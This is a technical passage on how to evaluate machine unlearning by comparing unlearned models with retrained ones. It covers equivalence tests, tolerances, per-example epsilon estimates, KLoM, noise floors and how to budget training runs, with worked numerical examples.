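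If a genuinely retrained model passes each check 95% of the time and the checks are independent, it has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of passing four checks and a 74% chance of passing six. An evaluator who requires every check to pass would therefore reject about a fifth of such models when using four checks and about a quarter when using six.

One remedy is to make each check more lenient. If each of four checks passes a perfect model 98.75% of the time, that model passes all four at least 95% of the time, however the metrics are related. This widens the tolerances more when there are few references. In the five-model example, the half-width for forget accuracy would grow from 2.35 to about 3.6 points. With 30 references, it would grow only from 2.1s to 2.7s.

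The correction is stricter than necessary when metrics are correlated, as forget accuracy and a membership attack often are. A rank test can account for this. For each metric, it measures how many standard deviations each model in the pool lies from the average of the other models. It then ranks the models by their largest distance on any metric. Because the retrained models go through the same calculation, the ranking accounts for both the number of metrics and any correlation between them.

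Averaging the metrics into one score also leaves a single check, but that check tests whether the average difference is within tolerance, not whether each metric's difference is. Knopov and Shvai give an example from a comparison of two training methods. Averaged over five test sets, the methods' scores differed by only 0.006, within the tolerance of 0.01. On two of the test sets, the differences were +0.028 and −0.012, both outside the tolerance, but they partly cancelled in the average.

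### Finding no difference does not show equality

A model can pass these checks and still differ from retrained models, since an evaluator can easily miss a difference when runs are few or noisy. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise notes that the overlapping error bars of several unlearning methods do not establish that the methods are equivalent.

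Chen and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, in five runs. None of the runs moved the map of internal features by more than the differences between runs. The training had clearly had some effect, because the model had become better at the task, so the researchers reported a "non-detection" rather than an absence of change.

Tests of exact equality have the opposite problem when data are plentiful. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, removed ten random images from the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared the outputs of different sets of models. Three of their four tests always rejected equality between ordinary retrained models and models retrained with a different batch size, or with half as many steps, even though none of these models had seen the ten images. The one test that allows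 some slack still rejected the shorter retraining every time at ε = 0.1, but never rejected an unlearning method that trains on random labels.

Small studies can therefore miss important differences, and large ones can count harmless differences as failures. To avoid both, the evaluator has to say in advance how large a difference would matter.

### Testing for equivalence

Equivalence testing came from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it much like the original. It reverses the usual burden of proof, so the evaluator chooses a tolerance δ and assumes that the two averages differ by at least δ unless the data show otherwise. The procedure uses two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the unlearning method's average could be δ or more below that of retraining, and the other whether it could be δ or more above. If the evaluator can reject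 both possibilities at the 5% level, they can treat the averages as equivalent within δ.

There is a simpler way to carry out the same procedure. Compute the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the averages,

(Ū − R̄) ± t · √(s_U²/n_U + s_R²/n_R)

and check whether all of it lies between −δ and δ. Ū and R̄ are the average results of n_U unlearned and n_R retrained models, and s_U and s_R are their standard deviations. The interval is a 90% one because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

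In the invented example, suppose five unlearned models average 85.7% with the same standard deviation of 0.77, so the difference from retraining is 0.5 points. The 90% interval for this difference runs from −0.4 to 1.4, which is inconclusive with δ = 1 point. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends beyond 1, so it does not establish equivalence.

If 20 models of each kind gave the same averages and spreads, the interval would shrink to between 0.1 and 0.9. The averages would then differ significantly but still be equivalent within one point, because the difference, though real, would be smaller than the evaluator had decided to care about.

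Small studies have almost no chance of proving equivalence. The comparison of training methods that Knopov and Shvai reanalyzed had two runs per method and a δ of 0.01. The observed difference was 0.006, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. They estimated that such a study would prove equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical.

An unsuccessful equivalence test doesn't prove a difference, although researchers sometimes read it that way. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compares unlearned language models with the original models on text they were supposed to retain. Many of the p-values were above 0.05, and the paper concludes that "equivalence is therefore rejected", but the tests had only failed to establish equivalence. One similarity score fell from 0.98 to 0.79 with a p-value of about 0.94, which is fairly strong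 evidence of a difference larger than the tolerance. But another fell from 0.99 to 0.89 with a p-value of 0.54, so the estimated difference was only slightly larger than the tolerance, and the true difference could easily be smaller than the tolerance.

### One model or the method's average

The prediction interval and the rank test check whether one unlearned model could plausibly be a retrained one, while TOST checks whether a method's average result is close to the average from retraining. So a method can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

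Suppose half of a method's models score 81% and the other half 89.4%. Their average is 85.2%, which exactly matches the average of the five retrained models, but every model is outside the interval of 82.9% to 87.5%, so a user who receives one of them doesn't benefit from the matching average.

If a method shifts every result up by one standard deviation of the retrained models, 83% of its models still fall within the central 95% range of retraining, so someone who checks only two or three will probably see nothing wrong. Comparing averages will reveal the shift with enough runs, because more runs reduce the uncertainty in an average. The range for a single model never becomes narrower than the spread of retraining, however many runs are added.

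For a claim about the average, the n_U in the formula should count original models rather than unlearning runs, because Lanyon and colleagues found that results usually vary more with the training seed than with the unlearning seed.

### How researchers choose the tolerance

Published tolerances follow no common rule. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) set theirs from the noise between runs. They studied SalUn, which updates only the weights that seem most relevant to the forgotten data, and compared it with updating random weights and updating all weights to see whether the choice matters. To measure what remained of the forgotten class, they averaged the internal features of five of its images and tested whether they could recognize other images of that class by their closeness to this average.

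The tolerance δ was set at 5 percentage points because recognition rates on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points between seeds. The three versions scored 93.2%, 93.9% and 93.6%, and two one-sided tests (TOST) confirmed that they were equivalent to each other. Retraining scored 41.5%, far below all three.

The 5-point tolerance is more generous than it sounds. The test used averages over three seeds for each of ten classes, and the ten-class averages had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.8 points between seeds. The 3 to 4 points presumably describe single classes. The generous tolerance didn't affect the conclusion, since the versions differed by at most 0.6 points, but a method that was consistently 3 points worse could also have passed. A tolerance based on noise should use the noise in the quantity being tested.

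On CIFAR-100, SalUn and retraining both averaged 25.5%, but SalUn's average had a standard deviation of 5.4 points between seeds, compared with 0.2 for retraining. An untrained network scored 22.4%, so the metric could hardly distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Habbati and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that SalUn removes as much as retraining does.

*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) uses two controls to help interpret its results, but neither alters the pass thresholds. The first, called a null refit, fine-tunes a language model a second time on all the data with new randomness, to measure how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. The second updates models with 200 new records, to measure how much ordinary maintenance changes them.

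Knopov and Shvai also argue against deriving δ from noise. They think it should be the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, and that it should be fixed before the experiment. They admit that the comparison they reanalyzed did not meet this standard, because its tolerance of 0.01 was set at the analysis stage.

### When noise makes the test lenient

A serious objection to basing tolerances on retraining noise is that it rewards noisy training. Suppose an unlearning method leaves forget accuracy 2 points too high. If retrained models have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an evaluator using 30 of them allows about 1 point either way, and the method fails. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the evaluator allows about 6 points, and the method usually passes with the same error. A developer can benefit from this without cheating, because short training, unstable fine-tuning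 and small forget sets all increase the spread.

The evaluator can at least exclude variation that doesn't come from the training recipe, such as differences caused by drawing a new forget set for each run.

Retraining can produce such scores too, so it would be unfair to fault a single unlearned model for one of them. But an error that appears in every unlearned model still counts against the method, because retrained models vary in both directions around their mean.

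In an invented example, the forget set contains 500 photos, and retrained models classify each of five photos correctly half of the time. An unlearning method removes the influence of the other 495 but leaves these five memorized, so every unlearned model classifies them correctly. Average forget accuracy rises by 2.5 photos in 500, or 0.5 points. If the standard deviation between retrained models is 1 point, nearly every unlearned model passes. Detecting the shift in the average with 80% probability would take more than 60 models of each kind, retrained and unlearned. Checking each photo separately would reveal with far fewer models that the method has failed completely for five people.

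Chen and colleagues also point out that, with their own method, a result within the range of run-to-run differences can't rule out a change that all the runs share.

*RULER* tests four unlearning methods for such small, consistent traces, using ten tabular datasets with ten training seeds each. On average, all four methods passed the usual checks on accuracy and membership inference. The paper then measures how similar each record's internal features are in the unlearned and retrained models. It compares the average similarity for forgotten records with the median for retained ones. Forgotten records were significantly less similar in 10 of 12 combinations of method and forget-set size.

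The differences are tiny, however, and depend on a choice in the calculation. Using the average similarity of retained records instead of the median reduced the number of significant results on a simpler test from 12 to 3 and changed the sign of five of the 12 differences. The study shows that pooling many runs can reveal shifts far too small for an ordinary check to detect, but it is weaker evidence that the methods leave real traces of the forgotten records.

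Equivalence testing with a fixed δ removes the reward for noise, because a larger spread widens the confidence interval and makes equivalence harder to prove. Knopov and Shvai calculated how many runs per method would give an 80% chance of proving equivalence within one percentage point if two methods were equal. For a language model judging whether film reviews are positive, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points and five runs were enough. On a small and unstable reasoning task, the standard deviation was 6.1 points and the test would need 636 runs. A developer with such a noisy recipe can't realistically prove equivalence to within a point, which is the right outcome because nobody knows whether the method works that well.

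Rare failures are an exception. If one run in 20 fails badly, five runs will usually include no failures, and the spread will look small. Knopov and Shvai warn that the test can then certify equivalence far too often. They recommend inspecting individual results first and estimating the failure rate separately.

### Absolute limits

The purpose of the removal should determine how much of the data's influence may remain. If a developer is removing poisoned examples that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, the limit could be a maximum rate of misbehavior. For a copyright claim, it could be the length of the passages the model reproduces. For personal data, it could be the share of people an attacker can identify as members of the training data while wrongly identifying very few others. If the examples were mislabeled, a wide tolerance on forget accuracy may be harmless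 as long as test accuracy improves.

Limits on damage to the rest of the model work the same way. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) accepts an unlearning method only if accuracy on retained data falls by at most 0.02 and calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, rises by at most 0.02. Both limits are relative to the original model, so noisier retraining does not loosen them.

Ribero and colleagues propose a different kind of limit, which tests whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. Their test accepted both valid retraining variants that the equality tests had rejected. It also accepted the random-label method, but always rejected fine-tuning, pruning and SSD (a weight-dampening method). The test is useful for finding methods that barely change the model, but it is too weak as a standard for success, because a method could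 leave nearly half of the original difference in place and still pass.

An absolute limit can't replace the comparison with retraining, because retrained models may exceed it too. *RULER* counts membership inference as harmless if the attack's accuracy is within 0.05 of the 0.50 expected from guessing. When 1% of the records were to be forgotten, the attack's accuracy against retrained models was 0.70 on a dataset of German credit applications and 0.56 on one about breast cancer. Those models were never trained on the forgotten records, so memorization can't explain the scores. Perhaps the forgotten records were easier to classify than the records the attack compared them with.

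Applying only the absolute limit would fail perfect unlearning on both datasets, while using only the retraining range might accept a model that leaks too much. When the two verdicts conflict, the evaluator should report both. If an unlearned model behaves like a retrained one but exceeds the limit, better unlearning won't help. Either the metric measures something other than the influence of the deleted data, or deletion alone can't achieve what the requester wanted.

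## Comparing the two distributions example by example

An unlearned model can match the average forget accuracy of retrained models and still treat individual examples very differently. Suppose a forget set has 100 photos, and 85% of retrained models classify each photo correctly, independently of the other photos (these figures are invented). Suppose also that an unlearning method produces models that always get the same 85 photos right and the same 15 wrong. Each of these models has a forget accuracy of 85%, exactly the retrained average. But fewer than one retrained model in a trillion would get all 15 of those photos wrong, so anyone who checks them can tell that the model was not retrained.

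Real methods can easily make such errors. Many of them increase the model's loss on the forgotten examples and should stop when it reaches a retrained model's level. The developer doesn't know that level, and it differs from example to example, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. They tracked individual CIFAR-10 images during a run of SCRUB, a popular method that pushes predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. For many forgotten images, the model's outputs first moved closer to those of retrained models and then moved away again. Whenever the developer stops, some examples will have changed too little and others too much, and these errors can cancel in the average.

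For a random forget set, the developer at least knows the average accuracy to aim for. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) proves that a retrained model's accuracy on n randomly chosen forgotten examples differs from its accuracy on new data by g or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2ng²). With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance of a difference of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. But the developer still doesn't know which examples a retrained model would get wrong.

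### From attacks to an estimate of ε

The (ε, δ) definition limits how much more likely any outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse. Triantafillou and colleagues estimate ε separately for each forgotten example:

1. Train N original models with different seeds, apply the unlearning method to each, and train N retrained models.
2. Show the example to all 2N models and record the probability p that each gives to the correct class, rescaled to ln(p/(1 − p)).
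3. Try many simple rules for guessing from this number whether a model is unlearned or retrained.
4. Convert each rule's error rates into a value of ε and keep the largest.
5. Turn each example's ε into points and average the points over the forget set.

The rescaling spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100% and makes the distribution closer to a bell curve. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99.9% becomes 6.9.

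Each rule is a simple attack. Some rules use one threshold and assign every model above it to the group with the higher median. Others use two thresholds and assign every model between them to the group whose values cluster more tightly. Triantafillou and colleagues keep the strongest attack because a weak attack's failure is little evidence that the unlearning method worked.

Let a be the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The rule then labels a share 1 − a of the unlearned models and a share b of the retrained models as "unlearned". The definition requires 1 − a ≤ e^ε · b + δ, so ε must be at least ln((1 − δ − a)/b). The same argument for the models labeled "retrained" gives a second lower limit, and the estimate is the larger of the two:

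ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − a)/b), ln((1 − δ − b)/a) }

Suppose there are 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained models, and δ is zero (the counts below are invented). The unlearned models tend to be more confident about one forgotten photo, so each rule labels a model as unlearned if its confidence is above the rule's threshold.

| Threshold | Unlearned models above it | Retrained models above it | a | b | ε̂ |
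|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08 |
| 4 | 30 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.02 | ln(0.30/0.02) = 2.71 |

The higher threshold misses most of the unlearned models, but it gives the larger ε because a model above it is 15 times as likely to be unlearned as retrained. This estimate depends on the only two retrained models above the threshold. With one, ε would have been 3.40, and with three, 2.30.

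The attacks also detect methods whose results vary too little, while a comparison of averages favors these methods. Suppose the two groups have the same mean, but the unlearned models' standard deviation is a quarter of the retrained models'. If both are normally distributed, 62% of the retrained models and 4.6% of the unlearned ones lie more than half a retrained standard deviation from the mean. A rule that uses this difference gives an ε of 2.6.

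Error rates of zero need special treatment because the formula would divide by zero. If a rule makes no errors of either kind, Triantafillou and colleagues set ε to infinity. If only one of the error rates is zero, they discard the rule because they assume a larger sample would have contained at least one error of the missing kind.

For the score, they sort the values of ε into bins 0.5 wide and give an example in bin n

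2/2ⁿ

points. They number the bins from 1, so an example with ε below 0.5 earns one point, and each further bin halves the points. The photo in the table has an ε of 2.71, which puts it in the sixth bin and earns it 1/32 of a point. (The paper's printed formula for n would start at 0, which doubles every score but leaves rankings unchanged.) The average over the forget set is the forgetting score, where higher is better. Triantafillou and colleagues then multiply it by two ratios, the unlearned models' retain and test accuracy divided by those of the retrained models, to penalize damage to the rest of the model.

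### What the forgetting score shows that accuracy does not

The 2023 competition used a classifier that predicts a person's age group from a photo of their face. The forget set was about 2% of the training images and contained every training photo of the people in it. After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top entries with established methods, using 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models for each score.

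Retrained models classified 85.6% of the forgotten photos correctly. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set left this figure at 93.6%, a gap of 8 percentage points, and had the lowest forgetting score. (The paper also calls fine-tuning's accuracy gap the "lowest", which must be a slip, because the same sentence says that fine-tuning does poorly on both measures.) Fine-tuning hardly forgets, and it therefore does poorly on both measures. However, several of the other methods had accuracy gaps similar to one another but very different forgetting scores. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap is not a good proxy for unlearning under the (ε, δ) definition.

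They also tried a simple membership inference attack that compares a model's losses on forgotten and test photos. They ran it on 500 unlearned and 500 retrained models and measured how much its success differed between the two groups. The competition entries again did better than fine-tuning, but their ranking differed from the one based on the forgetting score. The uncertainty was too large to say how closely the two measures agree.

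Several competition entries beat the established methods on the forgetting score, both before and after adjusting for accuracy. Sebastian, the entry with the best forgetting score, resets the 99% of weights with the smallest values and then retrains on the retain set. It also lost the most from the accuracy adjustment. The comparison favors the entries because their developers had spent weeks improving this score, although Triantafillou and colleagues also tuned the established methods on it. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, some entries lost their advantage with only light tuning, while Sebastian remained among the strongest.

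The methods also differ in their ε values for individual photos in ways the average doesn't show. Fine-tuning left several photos near the maximum of about 6. Unlike other top entries, one called Forget had very few photos above 4, so it might be the better choice for a developer who cares most about the worst-protected people. Some photos were hard for all twelve methods, but the hardest photos were often different for Forget and Sebastian, the two methods with the best forgetting scores.

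### Comparing histograms of margins

Georgiev and colleagues compare the same kind of distributions without an attacker. Their metric is the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, give the formula for the margin, in which f_k is the network's raw score for class k and y is the correct class:

margin = f_y − ln Σ_{k≠y} exp(f_k)

This equals ln(p/(1 − p)) under the usual conversion of raw scores into probabilities, so KLoM uses the same number as the ε estimate and differs only in how it compares the two groups.

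For each example, the evaluator collects margins from 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models and sorts each group into a histogram with 20 bins. If R_j and U_j are the shares of retrained and unlearned models in bin j, the score is

KLoM = Σ_j R_j · ln(R_j/U_j)

Identical histograms score zero. The formula fails when a bin contains models from only one group, so Georgiev and colleagues replace the other group's share of zero with 0.00001. This limits the score to about ln(100,000) = 11.5, which they round to 12. They also clip margins to the range from −100 to 100, because some methods produce extreme values.

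As an invented example, suppose a photo still influences the unlearned models. Of 100 retrained models, 50 have margins for that photo in a low bin and 50 in a high bin, while all 100 unlearned models are in the high bin. The low bin contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.00001) = 5.41, with 0.00001 replacing the unlearned models' share of zero. The high bin contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/1) = −0.35, so the KLoM is 5.06.

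Swapping the two groups changes the score a great deal. If all retrained models are in the low bin and half of the unlearned ones are in the high bin, KLoM is only ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, even though half of the unlearned models behave in a way that no retrained model did. KLoM is much more sensitive to bins that contain only retrained models than to bins that contain only unlearned ones. The ε estimate takes the larger of two limits, so it treats both directions alike. An evaluator could also compute KLoM in both directions.

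The width of the bins also matters. If the 20 bins cover the whole range from −100 to 100, each is 10 wide, and a single bin holds every margin from 0 to 10, or probabilities from 50% to 99.995%. An unlearned model could give the correct class of a forgotten photo a probability of 99.9% where retrained models give it 60%, and KLoM would still be zero. If the bins cover only the range of margins that occur for each example, they will be much narrower and will detect this difference. Both papers give the clipping range and the number of bins but not the bin edges. Anyone who reimplements KLoM should fix the edges in advance and publish them, since scores from different bins are not comparable.

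### What KLoM found

Georgiev and colleagues tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet. Besides random forget sets, they used groups of related images, such as dogs facing the same way. They computed KLoM for forgotten, retained and validation images (which no model trained on) and reported the 95th percentile of the scores in each set.

Existing gradient-based methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model alone. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the original model to copy a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and part of the retain set. This came close to the retrained distribution with less than 5% of the computing needed for full retraining. Stopping retraining early took more than 60% of that full amount to get as close on the forgotten images. The copying experiment shows that the original model can reach the right outputs with little further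 training, but it isn't a practical way to unlearn because the developer would already need a retrained model.

Their practical method, datamodel matching, predicts the retrained outputs instead. A datamodel is a statistical model that estimates how a network's output on one example would change if particular training examples were missing. Fine-tuning toward these predictions gave KLoM scores near those of full retraining. But the researchers first trained 20,000 networks on random halves of the data to build the datamodels, and they leave this one-time computation out of the comparison. They report that 1,000 networks are enough for effective unlearning, and that an approximation that needs less compute also beats earlier methods.

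A table of accuracies in the appendix shows why evaluators should not look at the forget set alone. For each method, Georgiev and colleagues picked the settings with the best KLoM on the forget set. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the forget set. When the forget set was a group of 500 related images, the chosen version of this method had an accuracy of 10.92%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes, compared with 88.46% for the retrained models. SCRUB's accuracy fell to about 82% for two other forget sets.

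In the same table, datamodel matching is 0.9 to 1.5 points more accurate than retraining on all nine forget sets. Georgiev and colleagues argue that a method with a low KLoM must be about as accurate as retraining, but they do not discuss this difference. Higher accuracy does not harm users, but a consistent gap of a point is large compared with the few tenths of a point by which retrained models usually differ. Evaluators should therefore also compare averages.

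Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used KLoM, again with 100 models of each kind, to study gradient ascent and a version that adds ordinary training on the retain set. Across many settings on CIFAR-10, most runs either barely changed the original model or badly damaged it. On one group of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On another group, some runs of the combined method came closer to retraining without breaking the model, but they needed about 25% of the compute of full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

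When the forget set was ten random images, a few runs of gradient ascent appeared to succeed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because the developer would have needed to know the right learning rate and stopping point in advance. Even a poor method can look good if someone tries enough settings on a small forget set and reports the one with the lowest KLoM. The same objection applies to the scores Georgiev and colleagues report for earlier methods, which are the best from a grid of settings, although there the selection helped the methods that lost.

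### A useless model that U-LiRA passes

In U-LiRA, a test that Hayes and colleagues introduced in 2024, an attacker sees a model's output on one example and guesses whether the model has unlearned that example or never saw it. The attacker uses many other models to learn what output to expect in each case. Unlearning passes the test if the attacker guesses right only 50% of the time.

Georgiev and colleagues point out that a model with the same margin for every input, say 7, would pass U-LiRA. The attacker always sees the value typical of unlearned examples, so it always answers "unlearned". This answer is right for all the unlearned examples and wrong for all the unseen ones, so the attacker's accuracy averages 50%. In their experiments, gradient ascent could reach nearly perfect U-LiRA scores just by damaging the model until its validation accuracy had dropped by about 20%.

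KLoM compares the unlearned models with retrained models whose accuracy the evaluator knows, so a useless model should fail, but whether it does depends on the bins. If the bins are 10 wide, a model that outputs a margin of 7 for every example falls in the same bin as most confident correct predictions. It would score zero, a perfect match, on every example where all the retrained models give the correct label a probability between 50% and 99.995%, and would fail only on the others.

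Rinberg and colleagues add that U-LiRA draws a new random forget set each time, so it can miss effects that appear only when a particular group of examples is removed together. But U-LiRA needs no bins and evaluates individual models, while KLoM evaluates only the unlearning method as a whole.

### Patterns across examples

Comparing the distributions one example at a time can miss differences in how results on different examples are correlated. Suppose a forget set contains two photos of one person, and retrained models get either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. Suppose also that unlearned models get each photo right half the time, independently. The two distributions match on each photo, but half of the unlearned models get exactly one photo right, which retrained models never do.

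A test on the outputs for all the examples together can detect this if it is sensitive to the right kind of difference. Ribero (2026) explains in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that maximum mean discrepancy, a standard test of this type, detects broad shifts well but can miss a change in one specific output. The tests she developed with Schrab and Gretton therefore combine several measures of distance. One of them, the hockey-stick divergence, follows the (ε, δ) definition directly. For a chosen ε, it is the smallest δ that satisfies one of the two inequalities. Ribero also cautions that the team used simplified versions of the unlearning methods, so the failures of fine-tuning, pruning and SSD in their CIFAR-10 experiments should not be treated as a ranking.

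### Scores above zero for identical distributions

Comparing two groups of retrained models rarely gives an ε or a KLoM of exactly zero, because each group is a finite sample. Searching for the strongest attack raises ε further, because one of the many thresholds tried will usually separate the two groups a little by chance.

We can easily work out the size of this effect at the ends of the distribution. If we label one of two large groups of retrained models "unlearned" and rank all the models from highest value to lowest, each of the top four is equally likely to come from either group. With probability 5/16, at least three of them come from the group with the higher median. If exactly three do, a threshold just below the fourth model has three models from one group above it and one from the other, so ε̂ is ln 3, or 1.10. If all four do, the attacker can lower the threshold until it includes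 the first model from the other group, and ε̂ is even higher.

The same thing can happen at the bottom of the list with the groups reversed. The chance that it happens at one or both ends is 1 − (11/16)², or 53%. So if δ is zero and the attacker may put the threshold anywhere, more than half of all examples will have an ε̂ of at least 1.10 even when there is nothing left to unlearn. Each of these examples scores at most 0.25, so a perfect method would have an average forgetting score of at most about 0.6 out of 1.

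Training more models doesn't remove this effect, because the top four models are just as likely to come mostly from one group among 2,000 as among 200. A larger δ helps. With 1,000 models in each group and δ = 0.01, the formula subtracts ten models from the count above the threshold, so three or four extreme models no longer matter. But the estimate then also ignores real differences that affect less than 1% of models. Triantafillou and colleagues write only that they fix δ at a small value.

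The number of models also limits how large a finite estimate of ε can be. The smallest nonzero error rate measurable with N models is 1/N. If a rule makes one error of each kind, the formula gives ln(N − 1), which is close to ln N. With 1,024 models this is 6.9, a little above the largest values that Triantafillou and colleagues observed. When separation is perfect, their rule raises the estimate from 6.9 to infinity. But zero errors among 1,000 models only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 0.3%. An infinite estimate therefore means only that ε is too large to measure with this many models.

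KLoM has a noise floor for similar reasons. Suppose all 100 unlearned models and 99 of the 100 retrained models are in one bin, and the last retrained model is in a second. The second bin adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.00001), or about 0.07, and the first subtracts 0.01, so the total is 0.06. If the outlier were an unlearned model instead, the total would be only 0.01.

Strays of this kind are common. If 1% of retrained models fall in some rare bin, the chance that a group of 100 contains none of them is 37%. There is about a 23% chance that the first group has at least one model in that bin and the second group has none. Bins that contain many models from both groups also add noise. With N models in each group, k such bins add about (k − 1)/N to the average score, which for groups of 100 is 0.01 with two bins and 0.09 with ten. Using narrower bins makes it possible to detect smaller differences,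 but it also increases the score that noise alone produces.

| Models in each group | Largest finite ε̂ | KLoM from one stray retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.004 |

With ten models in each group, neither metric is very informative about a single example. One unusual retrained model would produce a KLoM of 0.83, and ε̂ could not distinguish an outcome that was ten times more likely after unlearning from one that was a thousand times more likely.

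### Checks by the researchers

Triantafillou and colleagues tested whether their attacker overfits its thresholds to the models used to choose them. They chose the thresholds on 1,024 models of each kind and measured the error rates on another 1,024 of each. Before measuring, they smoothed the new models' distributions, because a threshold could otherwise produce no errors on them. Forgetting scores rose, as one would expect if some of the original attacks had succeeded by luck. They describe the effect as not severe, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

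They also varied the number of models used to measure the errors, while still choosing the thresholds on 1,024. More models gave slightly lower forgetting scores, but the differences were well within the error bars and the order again stayed the same. This doesn't show that fewer models would be enough overall, because the attacker always had 1,024 to learn from.

Rinberg and colleagues tested KLoM by comparing original with retrained models on CIFAR-10, using between 2 and 100 of each, and found that 100 were enough for a reliable comparison. Because original and retrained models differ on the forget sets, the test shows how many models it takes for the score to stabilize, but not what the score would be if the models did not differ.

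These checks support using the metrics to rank methods. An evaluator also needs retraining's own score to judge whether a method is as good as retraining. Georgiev and colleagues also plot full retraining, which provides this baseline as long as the retrained models being scored are different from those used as the reference.

### Two groups of retrained models

To measure the noise floor, the evaluator retrains two separate groups of N models, A and B, and treats B as if an unlearning method had produced it. Everything else must stay the same as in the test of the unlearned models, including the number of models, the thresholds or bins, δ and the way of combining examples. Comparing B with A gives a floor for each example, which the evaluator uses to judge the scores from comparing the unlearned models with A.

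Suppose the forget set has 500 photos, and ε̂ between the two retrained groups is below 2.4 for 95% of them (all figures here are invented). The photo with an ε̂ of 2.71 is above that level, but so are 25 photos when the retrained groups are compared with each other. If 30 photos exceed 2.4 after unlearning, the method may be as good as retraining, but if 200 do, it has probably left traces in many of them. The evaluator can shuffle the models between A and B and repeat the comparison to see how much the count of 25 varies, which may be considerable because every photo's score comes from the same models.

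The floor also differs between photos. The KLoM between A and B will usually be near zero for a photo that every retrained model classifies with nearly the same confidence, and higher for a photo on which their confidence varies more. Where possible, the evaluator should compare each photo's KLoM with that photo's own floor, averaged over several shuffles.

An average or percentile over the forget set can hide a few memorized examples. Five memorized photos among 500, each with a KLoM of 5.06, raise the average by only 0.05 and do not affect the 95th percentile. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the largest ε instead, but many methods had similar worst cases, so it barely distinguished them. An evaluator can publish the score used for ranking together with a list of the examples furthest above their floors. Since the largest of 500 noisy scores will be high by chance, each example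 on that list needs a second test with new unlearned and retrained models.

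## How many training runs, unlearning runs and retrained models to pay for

An evaluator has to divide a limited budget between training original models, running the unlearning method on them, and retraining models without the forget set. Each of these activities has its own random choices, so a metric such as forget accuracy has three separate variances:

- σ²_retrain is the variance among retrained models.
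- σ²_train is the variance that comes from the choice of original model. Two originals with different training seeds can give different results after unlearning, even when each result is an average over many unlearning runs.
- σ²_unlearn is the variance among repeated unlearning runs from the same original.

An evaluator who trains one original and unlearns it ten times, as is common, learns only about σ²_unlearn.

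### Why repeated unlearning cannot replace more originals

Suppose an evaluator trains I originals and runs the unlearning method J times on each, with a new unlearning seed every time. The result of run j on original i is

Z_ij = μ + a_i + b_ij

where μ is the method's true average, a_i is the shift caused by original i, and b_ij is the shift caused by the unlearning seed. Averaging the J results for one original shrinks the b terms, because they differ from run to run. It does nothing to a_i, which is the same in every run. The average for one original therefore has variance σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J. Averaging over I independent originals divides this by I:

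var(average) = (1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)

With one original, the variance can never fall below σ²_train, however large J is. Lanyon and colleagues apply this formula to unlearning and describe the balance between the two terms with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is σ²_train / (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn). Repeated unlearning is enough on its own only if the ICC is zero. If the ICC is 1, the method is deterministic, so ten runs from one original all give the same number, and the reported spread of zero can be mistaken for perfect stability.

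### The best number of unlearning runs per original

Let c_train be the cost of training an original and c_unlearn the cost of unlearning and evaluating it once. A budget C pays for about C/(c_train + J·c_unlearn) originals, so the variance of the average is

(c_train + J·c_unlearn) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on J. One is J·c_unlearn·σ²_train, which grows with J, and the other is c_train·σ²_unlearn/J, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

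J = √(σ²_unlearn/σ²_train × c_train/c_unlearn)

Lanyon and colleagues round this up to a whole number. For UNSIR, a method that damages what a model knows about a class and then repairs the rest, they measured an average σ²_train of 38.6 and σ²_unlearn of 22.9 for forget accuracy, in squared percentage points. Training took 995 seconds on average. They list 25 seconds for unlearning, which can't include the 180 seconds of evaluation they say is part of such times. Adding the 180 seconds roughly reproduces the numbers of seeds they recommend, so the right time is probably 205 seconds. The formula then gives J = 1.7, which rounds up to 2.

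This is what ten hours of computing would buy at those costs:

| Unlearning runs per original | Originals | Standard error of average forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.43 points |
| 2 | 25 | 1.41 points |
| 3 | 22 | 1.45 points |
| 10 | 11 | 1.93 points |
| 170 | 1 | 6.22 points |

Any small J is about equally good. Spending the whole budget on one original makes the error more than four times as large.

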